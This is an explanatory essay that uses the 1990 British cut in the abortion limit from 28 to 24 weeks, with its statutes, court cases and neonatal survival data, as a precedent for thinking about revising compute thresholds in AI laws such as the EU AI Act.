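# The 1990 cut in the British abortion limit from 28 to 24 weeks as a precedent for revising AI compute thresholds

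## What a numerical threshold in law stands for

In 1990 the UK Parliament set a limit of 24 weeks of pregnancy for most abortions in Great Britain. The limit had been 28 weeks in practice, and the usual explanation for the change is that doctors had learned to keep more very premature babies alive. More than three decades later, the European Union, California and New York began to pass laws that place extra duties on companies that train an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a set amount of computation. Critics say that technology has already made these thresholds outdated too. The 1990 change looks like a precedent for revising them, but how good a precedent it is depends on why legislators put such numbers into law.

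A threshold is a number in a law at which duties, permissions or prohibitions change. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity of interest with a fixed value and puts whoever exceeds that value under closer scrutiny. Its examples come from many areas of American law. The Federal Reserve applies stricter supervision to banks with $250 billion or more in assets, and children's products may not contain more than 100 parts per million of lead.

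### The driving age

The minimum age for driving a car is 17 for most people in Great Britain. Legislators set a minimum age to keep people off the road who lack the judgement to drive safely. That judgement is the criterion, the property they care about. They cannot look it up for every teenager in the country, so they use age as a proxy, a more easily measured quantity that takes the criterion's place, and set the number at 17. A legislature could keep the proxy and move the number to 18, or keep the criterion and replace age with, say, a psychological assessment.

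Age is a practical legal criterion. A birth certificate establishes it with almost no effort, two officials who look at the same certificate will reach the same answer, and a parent can work out years ahead on what day a child may start to drive. Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, makes the general case for such rigid rules, drawing on the nineteenth-century German jurist Rudolph von Ihering, who used age as a prime example. Officials who must go by a bare fact have little room for bias or corruption. People who know in advance when the state will step in can plan accordingly, which also makes them more likely to behave as the state wishes.

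A numerical threshold fits its purpose imperfectly. Kennedy gives the example of an age of majority of 21, assuming that lawmakers want to withhold legal capacity from people too immature to have free will. The rule will withhold it from many people who lack free will, but not all, and from some who have it. Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive when it catches cases outside its purpose, such as a careful 16-year-old kept off the road by the driving age, and under-inclusive when it misses cases within its purpose, such as a reckless 30-year-old who is entitled to a licence. In Kennedy's account, a legislature that adopts the rule anyway has judged that these errors do less harm than the arbitrariness and uncertainty of letting an official decide person by person.

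Moving the number reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If Parliament raised the driving age to 19, fewer reckless teenagers would drive but more careful ones would have to wait, and lowering it to 15 would do the reverse. Only a proxy that tracks the criterion more closely can reduce both kinds of error at once. Measuring the same proxy more finely does not help, since a birth date accurate to the minute would not better predict how someone drives. *Confronting Categorial Exclusions Based on Age* (Todres, 2023) quotes the philosopher Axel Gosseries, who points out that age matches the passage of time perfectly, but that it is an open question whether the passage of time matches ability.

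Driving law has a partial remedy, which is to use an age limit first and a driving test second. Age is an easy proxy to check, and it screens out most of the people who don't need to be examined. The test takes more work but comes closer to the criterion for the rest.

### Weeks of pregnancy and viability

In abortion law, the number is 24 and the proxy is gestational age, the length of the pregnancy. Doctors conventionally count it from the woman's last menstrual period and usually check it by ultrasound. The criterion is usually taken to be viability, roughly the fetus's capacity to survive outside the womb, though the exact meaning is disputed. A doctor can date a pregnancy to within days but can only predict whether a particular fetus would survive, and nobody can test that prediction without delivering the baby. So a limit in weeks can cover some later pregnancies in which the fetus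 could not have survived, and it excludes some earlier ones in which it could have survived with intensive care.

In its *Twelfth Report* (2007), the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee attributed the 1990 change to a reappraisal of viability, prompted by evidence of better outcomes for very premature babies. This account simplifies the law. The 28-week line came from a 1929 Act that treated 28 weeks of pregnancy as initial proof that a child was "capable of being born alive", a legal test with its own meaning. But the Committee's account makes 1990 attractive as a precedent, because it presents the lower limit as a response to a change in technology.

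### Training compute and capability

The AI models at issue are very long lists of numbers, called parameters. Engineers train a model by running data through it, usually a great deal of text, and adjusting the parameters a little at a time so that its predictions improve. Every adjustment takes arithmetic, and a floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single step of it, such as multiplying or adding two numbers with fractional parts. Training compute is the total number of these operations over the whole training process. It is easily confused with the speed of a computer chip, which engineers give in FLOP per second, but it is a running total, like the distance on a car's odometer.

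*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training that can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. The compute threshold in the EU AI Act is 10^25 FLOP, so reaching it would take about 53,000 of these chips running at full speed for a week, or roughly a thousand for a year. California and New York use a threshold ten times as high, 10^26 FLOP (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26, using assumptions about chip rental prices that they admit are optimistic.

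Legislators care about a model's capability and the risk of serious harm, for instance if someone uses the model to break into computer systems, rather than about the computation itself. Heim and Koessler link compute to risk in steps. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error; lower loss tends to go with greater capability; and greater capability tends to go with greater risk. Each of these correlations is imperfect, so the errors accumulate, and Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". *Recital 111* of the EU's AI Act (AI Act Service Desk) describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call it an "imperfect proxy".

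They use compute for much the same reasons that lawmakers use age. The Commission wanted conditions that are simple to check, because many companies must work out for themselves whether the rules apply to them. Advance notice matters even more. Bommasani and colleagues note that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, since it has to budget for the chips. It can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists, and can observe the effects on the public only after release. A duty to guard a model against theft during training is of little use if the developer learns only afterwards that the duty applied. Heim and Koessler recommend something close to the driving-licence arrangement, with compute as a first filter, followed by capability tests used to decide which precautions a developer must take.

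Both kinds of error occur in practice. The Commission uses a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is "general-purpose", meaning able to do a wide range of tasks. Its guidelines describe a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech, and the Commission exempts it because it lacks that range. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) reports that most of the AI company Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. If a 10^26 threshold is meant to identify the most capable models, it misses some of them.

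Lowering the threshold, the obvious response, brings back the trade-off. In November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to a proposed American threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, arguing that it would burden smaller developers and was about a hundred times below the leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Kaplan's figures, published a few days later, suggest that the gap is less than a hundredfold for much of Anthropic's range, but they don't address the burden on smaller developers.

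### Which quantity corresponds to which

| | Driving | Abortion | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Judgement at the wheel | Viability | Capability, and the risk that comes with it |
| Proxy | Age | Gestational age | Training compute |
| Number | 17 years | 24 weeks | 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP |
| Past the number | A permission begins | A permission ends, with exceptions | Extra duties begin |

Compute corresponds to gestational age, and capability corresponds to viability. As babies began to survive at earlier ages, a given number of weeks of gestation came with a better chance of life than before. The counterpart in AI is algorithmic efficiency. Better methods let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so a given number of FLOP comes with more capability than before. The growth in developers' use of compute is easily mistaken for the counterpart because it is the most visible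 fact about AI, but it doesn't change how much capability a given number of FLOP can produce.

Growth in the compute that developers use, by contrast, pushes more models over a fixed threshold. The research group Epoch AI warns that regulators who keep a fixed compute threshold will have to deal with a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. The equivalent in pregnancy would be a rise in the number of women who are more than 24 weeks pregnant. That would make more work for doctors and officials, but it would not be evidence about viability at 24 weeks.

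### Three reasons for changing a number

To keep the reasons separate, let *x* be the proxy and *f(x)* the typical level of the criterion at *x*, such as the chance of survival at *x* weeks or the capability of a model trained with *x* FLOP. Let *c* be the level of the criterion at which legislators want the legal position to change. They are looking for the number *T* for which *f(T) = c*.

The link between proxy and criterion, *f*, can itself change. If every school taught driving from the age of 12, a 16-year-old might come to drive as well as a 17-year-old does now, and a legislature with the same standard of safety would have grounds to lower the driving age. In this case, lawmakers can calculate both which way to move the threshold and how far. If better methods let AI developers reach a given capability with a third of the compute, lawmakers who wanted to keep the threshold at the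 same capability would cut it from 10^25 to about 3.3 × 10^24.

Measurement can improve while *f* stays the same. A country with poor birth records might set its driving age at 18 to be reasonably sure that every driver was at least 17, then lower it to 17 once its records were reliable. Better dating of pregnancies could justify a similar change, as could better knowledge of the criterion. Heim and Koessler observe that regulators set compute thresholds under great uncertainty, partly as a precaution, and expect the number to rise as regulators learn which models are actually dangerous. The threshold would then rise because regulators had a better estimate of the same models.

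Legislators can also change their aim, which is *c*. They might decide that fewer road deaths are worth more lost independence for teenagers, and raise the driving age even though teenagers drive no worse than before. In abortion law, they might give more weight to the fetus or to the woman at any given state of neonatal medicine. In AI law, they might decide to spare small companies. Heim and Koessler note that as chips get cheaper, more developers can afford to cross a fixed compute threshold, although no model at that threshold becomes riskier as a result. Regulators who raise the threshold to relieve those developers accept more risk in exchange for a lighter burden. EU legislators defined the capabilities that concern them as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so *c* rises whenever somebody builds a better model, without any new decision, whereas viability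 has no such moving reference point.

Lawmakers can also keep the number and replace the proxy, and Bommasani and colleagues want AI laws to provide for that as well.

These reasons call for different evidence. Doctors can show that survival at 24 weeks has improved, and engineers can show that a given capability now takes less compute, but neither group can show what chance of survival should end a permission or how much risk should trigger a duty. Legislators can also vote for the same number for different reasons. If Parliament moved to 24 weeks because the link between weeks of gestation and survival had shifted, the 1990 cut is a precedent for revising compute thresholds where the link between compute and capability has shifted. It lends much less support if Parliament was mostly settling a disagreement about aims. To use the precedent, we therefore need to know whether the 1990 cut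 reflected a changed link, better measurement or a new aim, and which of these applies to AI.

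## Three ways the law has drawn the line in pregnancy

In 1990 Parliament changed the legal effect of the limit as well as the number of weeks. Under the old law of England and Wales, the burden of proof passed from the prosecution to the doctor at 28 weeks. Under the new law, most abortions become illegal at 24 weeks. In the same period the United States Supreme Court used a rule with no set number of weeks, which let the line move as medicine improved.

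A driving law could use a fixed limit, a standard or a presumption. A fixed limit would bar everyone under 17 from driving. A standard would bar anyone who lacks adequate judgement, whatever their age. Under a presumption, Parliament would make it an offence to drive without adequate judgement, and tell courts to assume that a driver under 17 lacks it unless the driver shows otherwise. A capable 16-year-old could then drive lawfully, but might have to prove their judgement in court, and a reckless 30-year-old would be breaking the law by driving.

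If school lessons made 16-year-olds safer drivers, they could drive at once under the standard. They could also drive under the presumption, though each might have to prove in court that they were safe. Under the fixed limit, nothing would change until Parliament voted for a new number. In the earlier notation, a legislature that sets a fixed limit chooses *T*, and the level of the criterion at *T* changes with *f*. A legislature that adopts a standard chooses *c*, and *T* changes with *f*. A legislature that adopts a presumption writes *c* into the offence and uses *T* only to decide who must prove what.

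### A presumption at 28 weeks

The 28-week line began as a detail in a law about killing babies during birth. Lord Brightman, a former Law Lord who chaired a parliamentary committee on the subject, explained its origin in an October 1990 debate recorded in Hansard (1990), Parliament's official record. Abortion was already a crime, but English judges had decided that it was not an offence to kill a child that was still being born and did not yet have a wholly independent existence. Parliament passed the *Infant Life (Preservation) Act 1929* to close that gap.

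The new offence was child destruction, with a maximum sentence of penal servitude for life. A person committed it by wilfully causing the death of a child "capable of being born alive" before it had an existence independent of its mother, with intent to destroy its life. The prosecution also had to prove that the person had not acted in good faith solely to preserve the mother's life. The 28-week figure appears only in the next subsection, which is about evidence. Evidence that the woman had been pregnant for 28 weeks or more was "prima facie proof" that the child was capable of being born alive, so a court would accept this unless the defence showed otherwise.

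Roger Freeman, a junior health minister, explained to MPs in March 1990 how the 28-week presumption worked (Hansard, 1990). After 28 weeks, the defence had to prove that the fetus was not capable of being born alive, while before then the prosecution had to prove that it was. An abortion at 27 weeks could therefore be a crime, and one at 29 weeks could fall outside the offence if the fetus had a condition that would have prevented it from ever breathing. The EU AI Act's compute threshold is similarly a presumption that a developer may contest.

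As originally passed, the *Abortion Act 1967* legalised abortion on certain grounds without setting a limit in weeks. A doctor could end a pregnancy if two doctors believed in good faith that one of the grounds applied, such as a greater risk to the woman's health from continuing the pregnancy than from ending it. Section 5(1) left the 1929 Act in force, describing it in brackets as protecting "the life of the viable foetus". A doctor in England or Wales therefore needed a ground under the 1967 Act for an abortion, and the abortion could not amount to child destruction under the 1929 Act.

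The 1967 Act set no time limit of its own, though many accounts say it set one of 28 weeks. *Upper gestational limit*, a chapter of the Science and Technology Committee's 2007 report, states that the Act "originally stipulated" this limit. A letter in The Spectator's *Born alive* (1984) had already called it a "widespread error" to think that the law permitted abortion up to 28 weeks, and added that many doctors believed it. When MPs debated the change in April 1990, the Health Secretary, Kenneth Clarke, told them that it would put time limits into the 1967 Act "for the first time". The mistake is understandable, because doctors treated 28 weeks as a limit in practice, but it obscures the fact that an abortion before 28 weeks could already be illegal.

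The courts came close to that point in 1987, in *C v S*. An Oxford student wanted an abortion at 18 weeks, and her former boyfriend asked the courts to stop her, arguing that it would be child destruction. The Press' *Court refuses to halt abortion* (1987) reports that he lost in the High Court and then in the Court of Appeal, where Sir John Donaldson concluded that the fetus could not breathe if born at that stage, so aborting it was not a crime. The Law Lords declined to hear the case. According to the journal article *Abortion or child destruction*, all this took less than a week. If 28 weeks had been a limit, the judges could have dismissed the claim simply because the pregnancy was at 18 weeks. They relied instead on expert evidence that the fetus could not have breathed even after a surgical delivery, as *Consent for Caesarean Section* recounts. On that reasoning, the 1929 Act would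 have protected a fetus of the same age that could breathe.

Three years later a judge applied the same reasoning to a much later pregnancy. According to the headnote of *Rance v Mid-Downs Health Authority and Storr* (1990) in the Medical Law Reports, a scan at 25½ weeks raised suspicion of an abnormality, but nobody told the mother or arranged another scan, and her son had spina bifida. She sued for the lost chance to end the pregnancy. She would have been about 27 weeks pregnant by the time she could have had an abortion. The health authority denied negligence and, according to the student case note *Rance v Mid Downes Health Authority*, argued that an abortion would have been illegal anyway because the fetus was by then capable of being born alive. Mr Justice Brooke agreed with the authority in February 1990, although the law reports that lawyers usually cite date from 1991.

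Brooke's test was whether the child could live by "breathing through its own lungs alone", without any connection to its mother. The Court of Appeal in Northern Ireland (2013) adopted the test for Northern Ireland's equivalent offence. The test does not require the child to survive for long. Lord Brightman told the Lords that, as a matter of law, even a few minutes would probably be enough, whereas most doctors took the words to mean sustained survival.

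How medical progress affects the presumption depends on which of these readings is right. If "capable of being born alive" means able to survive and grow up, every improvement in intensive care brings more fetuses within the offence. On Brooke's reading the effect is much smaller, because a baby who breathes for three hours and dies was capable of being born alive, whether or not an incubator would have saved it. New treatments would matter mainly if they enabled immature lungs to work that otherwise would not have worked at all, or if they gave prosecutors better evidence about what a fetus of a given age could do.

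The ruling left doctors unsure at what week an abortion became unlawful. The Conservative MP Ann Widdecombe, an opponent of abortion, welcomed it the next day. In a Commons motion, *Ruling On Abortion*, Widdecombe (1990) cited a baby in Carlisle who had lived for three hours after an abortion at 21 weeks, and concluded that thousands of late abortions were illegal. In the March debate she said the lawful limit was 22 weeks at the latest and probably 20. Freeman would not say whether she was right. The radiologist in *Rance* had believed the limit was 19 weeks, while other doctors had used 28. Prosecutions might have settled the question, but Widdecombe thought there had been only one.

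The statutory presumption remained at 28 weeks after the 1990 reform. The British Medical Association's *Update on the decriminalisation of abortion* (2017) put the medical threshold of viability at around 24 weeks and noted that future advances might lower it. A court would have to consider any rebuttal of the 28-week presumption on the facts of the individual case.

### A fixed limit at 24 weeks

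In early 1987 the Bishop of Birmingham proposed keeping this arrangement and lowering the number, in a single-clause bill that replaced 28 weeks with 24 in the 1929 Act. He argued in his speech (Hansard, *Infant Life Preservation Bill HL*) that medicine had advanced since 1929. His bill would have shifted the burden of proof for pregnancies between 24 and 28 weeks and left everything else alone, including the single exception for preserving the mother's life. Lord Houghton of Sowerby, who led the opposition, accepted 24 weeks as the aim but objected to the means. The bill died in the Lords two weeks before *C v S*. The Spectator's leading article *Live Issue* (1987) reported a suspicion among legal theorists that the father in that case was trying to obtain from judges what Parliament had just refused.

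The Government came to support the same amendment. In March 1990, Baroness Hooper said for the Government that it favoured reducing the age in the 1929 presumption to 24 weeks, in line with medical advice (Hansard, 1990). Changing only the number, while keeping the criterion and the legal form, would have been the closest parallel to updating a compute threshold, but Parliament adopted a different scheme.

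The scheme came from Brightman's committee through a bill by Lord Houghton, which derived "directly" from the committee's report, according to Hansard's *Abortion Amendment Bill HL*. Houghton proposed a limit of 24 weeks for most abortions and no limit in three cases: to save the woman's life, to prevent serious damage to her health, and where the fetus had a serious abnormality. He also wanted to exempt doctors from the 1929 Act if they followed the abortion law. He told the Lords that keeping the 1929 Act in 1967 had been "almost an afterthought", and that a doctor who carried out an abortion that was lawful under the abortion law could still be prosecuted under the 1929 Act. The Lords passed his bill on 7 March 1990 and sent it to the Commons. The bill never became law, but its main elements were added to a government bill on embryo research that did.

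They are in the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, Section 37*, which came fully into force on 1 April 1991. Subsection (1) rewrote the grounds for abortion as four paragraphs:

- (a) The pregnancy "has not exceeded its twenty-fourth week", and continuing it would involve a greater risk to the physical or mental health of the woman, or of her existing children, than ending it.
- (b) The abortion is necessary to prevent grave permanent injury to the woman's physical or mental health.
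- (c) Continuing the pregnancy would involve a greater risk to the woman's life than ending it.
- (d) There is a substantial risk that the child would be seriously handicapped.

Only paragraph (a) sets a limit in weeks, but by Houghton's figures, about 181,000 of the 183,000 abortions in England and Wales in 1988 were for reasons that now fall under it.

Subsection (2) extended an existing rule to paragraph (b), letting doctors consider the woman's circumstances when they judge the risk to her health. Subsection (3), which is unrelated to the time limit, allowed the health minister to approve whole classes of places for abortions carried out mainly with medicines. Under subsection (4), a doctor who ends a pregnancy in accordance with the 1967 Act can no longer be guilty of child destruction under the 1929 Act. Subsection (5) allows a doctor to end the life of one fetus in a multiple pregnancy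 and leave another, if the first has a serious abnormality or one of the other grounds applies.

For England and Wales, the combined effect was as follows.

| Reason for the abortion | Stage | Before April 1991 | From April 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to the health of the woman or her children | Up to 24 weeks | Lawful unless the fetus was capable of being born alive | Lawful |
| Same | 24 to 28 weeks | Unlawful if the prosecution could prove that the fetus was capable of being born alive | Unlawful |
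| Same | After 28 weeks | Unlawful unless the defence could prove that it was not | Unlawful |
| Serious handicap | After 24 weeks | Unlawful if the fetus was capable of being born alive | Lawful until birth |
| Grave permanent injury to the woman | After 24 weeks | Unlawful if the fetus was capable of being born alive, unless done to preserve her life | Lawful until birth |
| Risk to the woman's life | Any | Lawful if done only to preserve her life | Lawful if continuing the pregnancy is the greater risk |

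The law became stricter for abortions on the main ground after 24 weeks, and this is the change people remember. Few women had abortions that late on any ground. Hooper counted 22 in England and Wales in 1988 and Viscount Craigavon counted one in Scotland, which matches Freeman's total of 23 for Great Britain.

The law became more permissive in the other rows, and these changes affected more people. An abortion for serious handicap no longer had to take place before the fetus could breathe, and doctors who performed abortions shortly before 24 weeks no longer had to worry about *Rance*. Widdecombe put the number of abortions after 22 weeks at about 2,000 a year. She was campaigning against them, but the Bishop of Birmingham had given a figure of 1,185 for 1985 between the 23rd and 24th weeks alone. If Brooke's test covered many of these, Parliament legalised far more abortions before 24 weeks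 than it prohibited after.

In October 1990 Baroness Elles tried to restore the link with the 1929 Act, warning that abortion would otherwise be freely available "up to term". Lord Brightman replied that the time limit would be lifted only in exceptional circumstances: to save the woman's life, to spare her permanent invalidity, or in cases of serious handicap in the child. Lord Robertson of Oakridge objected that this description was too narrow. Paragraph (c) requires only that continuing the pregnancy pose a greater risk to the woman's life than ending it, and it sets no minimum risk.

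Elles also argued that late abortions were rare because doctors feared the 1929 Act. In reply, Craigavon pointed to Scotland, where the Act had never applied. Of about 10,000 abortions a year there, three took place after 24 weeks in 1986, two in 1987 and one in 1988. The rate in England and Wales in 1988 was about 1.2 per 10,000, so late abortions were roughly as rare without the Act as with it. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they don't support the idea that the Act was preventing many late abortions. Elles withdrew her amendment.

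Scotland is also an exception to the cut from 28 weeks to 24. The Science and Technology Committee lists the 1929 Act as applying only in England and Wales, and the 1967 Act as applying in Scotland as well. Scotland therefore had no 28-week presumption to replace, and the 24-week limit was the first limit in weeks in its abortion legislation. Neither Act applied in Northern Ireland, which had its own offence of child destruction. The 2014 text of *Provisions as to Offences, Sentences, Penalties and Costs*, part of a Northern Ireland criminal justice Act of 1945, still contains the 28-week presumption.

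Even a fixed limit needs a rule for counting. Doctors call the first day of a woman's last period day 0, so her 24th week runs from 23 weeks and 0 days to 23 weeks and 6 days. From 2002 the health department's forms allowed abortions on the main ground at 24 weeks and 0 days, but in 2018 the department told doctors that this was a day too late. The British Pregnancy Advisory Service, a charity, challenged this in court. It had applied to use the later date at 62 clinics. In the Court of Appeal's *British Pregnancy Advisory Service, R (on the application of)* (2020), Lady Justice Nicola Davies found the words of the Act debatable but not ambiguous, and upheld the earlier date. This dispute was over a single day, whereas informed people had disagreed by as much as nine weeks under the presumption.

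Parliament lowered the limit after survival had improved, but that certainty means further improvements cannot change which abortions are lawful unless Parliament votes again. If hospitals learn to save most babies born at 22 weeks, an abortion on the main ground at 23 weeks will remain as lawful as before. Under the 1929 Act, a prosecutor could at least have argued that the new evidence brought such a fetus within the offence, but subsection (4) removed that possibility for doctors who follow the abortion law.

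### A standard that moves with medicine

In the United States, the Supreme Court used viability itself as the line for almost half a century. In *Roe v. Wade* (1973) it held that the Constitution protected a woman's right to an abortion, and divided pregnancy into three stages. During the first trimester, roughly the first three months, the decision belonged to the woman and her doctor. After that, a state could regulate abortion to protect her health. Once the fetus was viable, a state could prohibit abortion except to preserve the woman's life or health, though *Roe* did not require it to.

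Justice Harry Blackmun, who wrote the Court's opinion, described a viable fetus as one potentially able to live outside the womb, even with artificial aid. He noted that doctors usually placed this at about 28 weeks but that it could happen as early as 24. Those figures described medicine in 1973, and the rule did not depend on them. In *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979) the Court barred legislatures from making weeks of gestation, or any other single factor, decisive. The doctor had to judge the particular fetus. American states therefore could not override the doctor's judgement of viability with a fixed number of weeks, as Parliament did in 1990.

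A state could still presume viability at a set week. Missouri required doctors to check for viability before an abortion if they believed the woman was at least 20 weeks pregnant, and the Court upheld the requirement in *Webster v. Reproductive Health Services* (1989). Chief Justice William Rehnquist described it as essentially a presumption of viability at 20 weeks, which the doctor could rebut with tests. No fetus was viable at 20 weeks, but an estimate of gestational age could be wrong by up to four weeks, so the state set the number early enough to allow for the error.

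Justice Sandra Day O'Connor had attacked the whole *Roe* framework in her dissent in *City of Akron v. Akron Center for Reproductive Health* (1983). The majority struck down a local rule requiring abortions after the first trimester to take place in a hospital, partly because clinics could by then perform many of them safely. O'Connor argued that as abortions became safer, the point at which a state could regulate for the sake of the woman's health would keep moving later in pregnancy, while better care of premature babies would move viability earlier. *Roe*, she wrote, was "clearly on a collision course with itself". She added that judges and legislators were in no position to keep up with the medical literature, and that a state's interest in potential life was just as strong before viability as after it.

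Part of O'Connor's argument was a forecast that proved wrong. She thought that viability in the first trimester might be possible in the not too distant future, but nearly forty years later the parties defending *Roe* still put viability at 23 or 24 weeks. A line that follows technology moves only as fast as the technology does, which in this case was slowly. Her last point does not depend on any forecast, because it concerns whether viability is the right criterion.

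O'Connor still helped to save the viability rule in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992). She, Anthony Kennedy and David Souter wrote a joint opinion that discarded the trimesters and kept viability as the earliest point at which a state could ban abortion. They acknowledged that viability had moved from about 28 weeks to 23 or 24, and thought it might move slightly earlier. In their view, this changed when the state's interest became strong enough to justify a ban, but not the reason for drawing the line at viability. They reasoned that a viable fetus has a realistic possibility of life outside the womb, so the state can reasonably protect it as a second life. They also relied on precedent and saw no more workable line. They saw some fairness in this line too, because a woman who has not acted by then has in some sense accepted that the state may intervene.

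They also wrote that legislatures may draw lines that look arbitrary without having to justify them, but courts may not. A parliament can choose 24 weeks because it is a tolerable compromise, while a court that enforces a constitutional right has to explain why the right weakens at one point and not another. There was at least an explanation for drawing the line at viability.

The explanation did not satisfy the majority in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), which upheld a Mississippi ban on most abortions after 15 weeks and overruled both *Roe* and *Casey*. Justice Samuel Alito's opinion repeated an old complaint by the legal scholar John Hart Ely that *Roe* had mistaken "a definition for a syllogism", meaning that the Court had said what viability was without showing why it should matter. Alito also objected that the line moves. In the nineteenth century a fetus might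 not have been viable until 32 or 33 weeks, though fetuses had not changed since then. Viability also varies by place. A fetus of 24 weeks may be viable while its mother is in a city with an advanced hospital but not if she travels somewhere remote, and Alito could see no reason why its constitutional status should change on the way.

This objection is strong if viability is meant to mark a change in the fetus's moral standing. It is weaker if viability marks the point at which the state can offer an alternative, because whether somebody else can keep the baby alive does depend on the date and the nearest hospital. Alito's other objection applies in both cases. Even a doctor who knew a fetus's exact chance of survival would need to know what chance was high enough to count as viable, and Alito asked whether that was 10 per cent, 25 or 50.

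## What viability means and how it is measured

People cannot answer Alito's question about what chance of survival makes a fetus viable until they agree on what counts as survival and which babies to include. British doctors, judges and MPs have disagreed about both. The Government long left the matter to the medical profession. In 2003 a health minister told MPs that her department had issued no guidance on when a fetus becomes viable, according to Hansard's *foetus viability*.

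### What counts as surviving

In the least demanding sense, a baby is viable if it shows signs of life at birth, such as a breath or a heartbeat. The Science and Technology Committee gave the example of a baby born without most of its cerebral hemispheres but able to use its lungs. Mr Justice Brooke read the word similarly in *Rance*, where he thought Parliament had used "viable" in 1967 as shorthand for "capable of being born alive".

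Neil Marlow, then president of the British Association of Perinatal Medicine, called this property vitality. He reserved "viability" for the ability to survive the first weeks and grow into an adult (Science and Technology Committee, *Minutes of Evidence*, 2007). Researchers can't wait for babies to grow up, so they usually count survival to discharge, meaning the baby leaves hospital alive. A stricter measure is survival without severe disability, which takes years of follow-up.

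*The EPICure study* (2000), which Marlow helped to lead, is the main British source for both measures. It covered all births from 20 to 25 weeks in the United Kingdom and Ireland between March and December 1995, a total of 4,004. Hospitals admitted 811 of the babies to intensive care, and 314 of those (39%) survived to discharge. Researchers reassessed the survivors at intervals up to the age of ten. The counts below come from the Committee's summary, and the percentages are shares of babies born alive.

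| | 22 weeks | 23 weeks | 24 weeks | 25 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born alive | 138 | 241 | 382 | 424 |
| Died in the delivery room | 116 | 110 | 84 | 67 |
| Admitted to intensive care | 22 | 131 | 298 | 357 |
| Survived to discharge | 2 (1%) | 26 (11%) | 100 (26%) | 186 (44%) |
| Known to be alive at six without severe disability | 1 (1%) | 17 (7%) | 52 (14%) | 118 (28%) |

Viability, measured by survival to discharge in 1995, would begin at 23 weeks with Alito's 10 per cent threshold, at 24 weeks with his 25 per cent and somewhere after 25 weeks with his 50 per cent. The 23- and 24-week columns cover babies born in the last week before the legal limit for most abortions and just after it.

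All 382 babies born at 24 weeks showed signs of life. Of these, 100 went home, and 52 were known to be alive at age six without a severe disability. The last figure is a minimum because the researchers lost touch with another 25 children.

Whether to count disability is partly a question of values, so people who accept the same figures can disagree about which ones matter. The Family Planning Association, a charity that supported the 24-week limit, told the Science and Technology Committee that survivors at 22 and 23 weeks were too few, and too often disabled, to be evidence of viability. Of the 26 babies born at 23 weeks who survived to discharge, it noted, only 12% had no impairment at age six. John Wyatt, a professor of neonatal medicine at University College London, accepted that many such children had problems, but told the Committee that this did not mean their lives had no value.

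### Which babies to count

Neonatal viability concerns babies born alive, while abortion law deals with fetal viability, which concerns fetuses still in the womb. Fetal viability is lower because some fetuses alive when labour begins die before birth. In EPICure, 61% of babies born at 23 weeks and 40% of those born at 24 weeks were born dead. The study did not separate deaths before labour from deaths during it, so its data cannot be used to calculate fetal survival exactly.

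The effect on the survival rate is large. At 24 weeks, the number of survivors is always 100, but the Committee gives three different rates:

- 33% of the babies admitted to intensive care survived.
- 26% of the babies born alive survived.
- Roughly 13 to 20% of the fetuses alive at the onset of labour survived.

The bottom of the last range looks too low. If 382 live births were 60% of all births at 24 weeks, there were about 637 births. Even if every stillborn baby had been alive when labour began, 100 survivors would be 16% of that total.

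In the notation used earlier, *f*(24 weeks) could be 33%, 26% or less than 20% for the same babies in the same hospitals. Someone who compared an old rate based on live births with a new one based on admissions could conclude that medicine had advanced when only the denominator had changed. This mistake is easy to make because studies use both denominators. *Survival outcomes among periviable infants*, a systematic review of 69 studies, found that 39 reported survival as a share of live births and 59 as a share of admissions, with some reporting both.

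The choice of denominator also matters in political argument. In a letter to MPs published by the British Maternal and Fetal Medicine Society (BMFMS), doctors opposed a lower abortion limit and noted that only 5% of babies born at 22 weeks in England and Wales in 2020–21 survived to discharge. The study they cited, *Effect of national guidance on survival for babies born at 22 weeks' gestation* (Smith, van Blankenstein and colleagues, 2023), counted 39 survivors. They were 5% of all births at that age, including stillbirths, but 8% of babies alive at the onset of labour, 12% of live births and 29% of babies admitted for neonatal care, so a campaigner for a lower limit could quote 29% just as accurately.

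The Committee preferred to calculate survival as a share of live births rather than of admissions, because a hospital that never admits its weakest babies will report a higher survival rate among those it does admit. But Elizabeth Draper, an epidemiologist in Leicester whom the Committee quoted, pointed out that staff may not record the sickest babies as born alive where no paediatrician sees them. Counting every fetus alive at the onset of labour avoids this problem and is the most relevant measure for abortion law, but it requires records that EPICure did not have.

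### Three ages of viability

The Committee found that the "age of viability" could mean three different things. It could be the earliest age at which any baby survives, which was 22 weeks in EPICure, based on two survivors. It could also be the age at which most babies survive. Among live births, survival was below 50% in every week studied, so that age was 26 weeks or later. Among babies admitted to intensive care, it was 25 weeks, when 186 of 357 survived.

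Viability could also mean the age at which a particular baby could survive, which no table can provide. *Neonatal Outcome and Treatment Perspectives of Preterm Infants at the Border* (Schuler, Bedei et al., 2022) lists other factors that affect the outcome. Girls do better than boys, heavier babies better than lighter ones, and single babies better than twins. Steroids given to the mother before birth also help. A heavy girl at 23 weeks may have better prospects than a light twin boy at 24. The US Supreme Court had this meaning in mind in *Colautti* when it insisted that the doctor judge the viability of the particular fetus.

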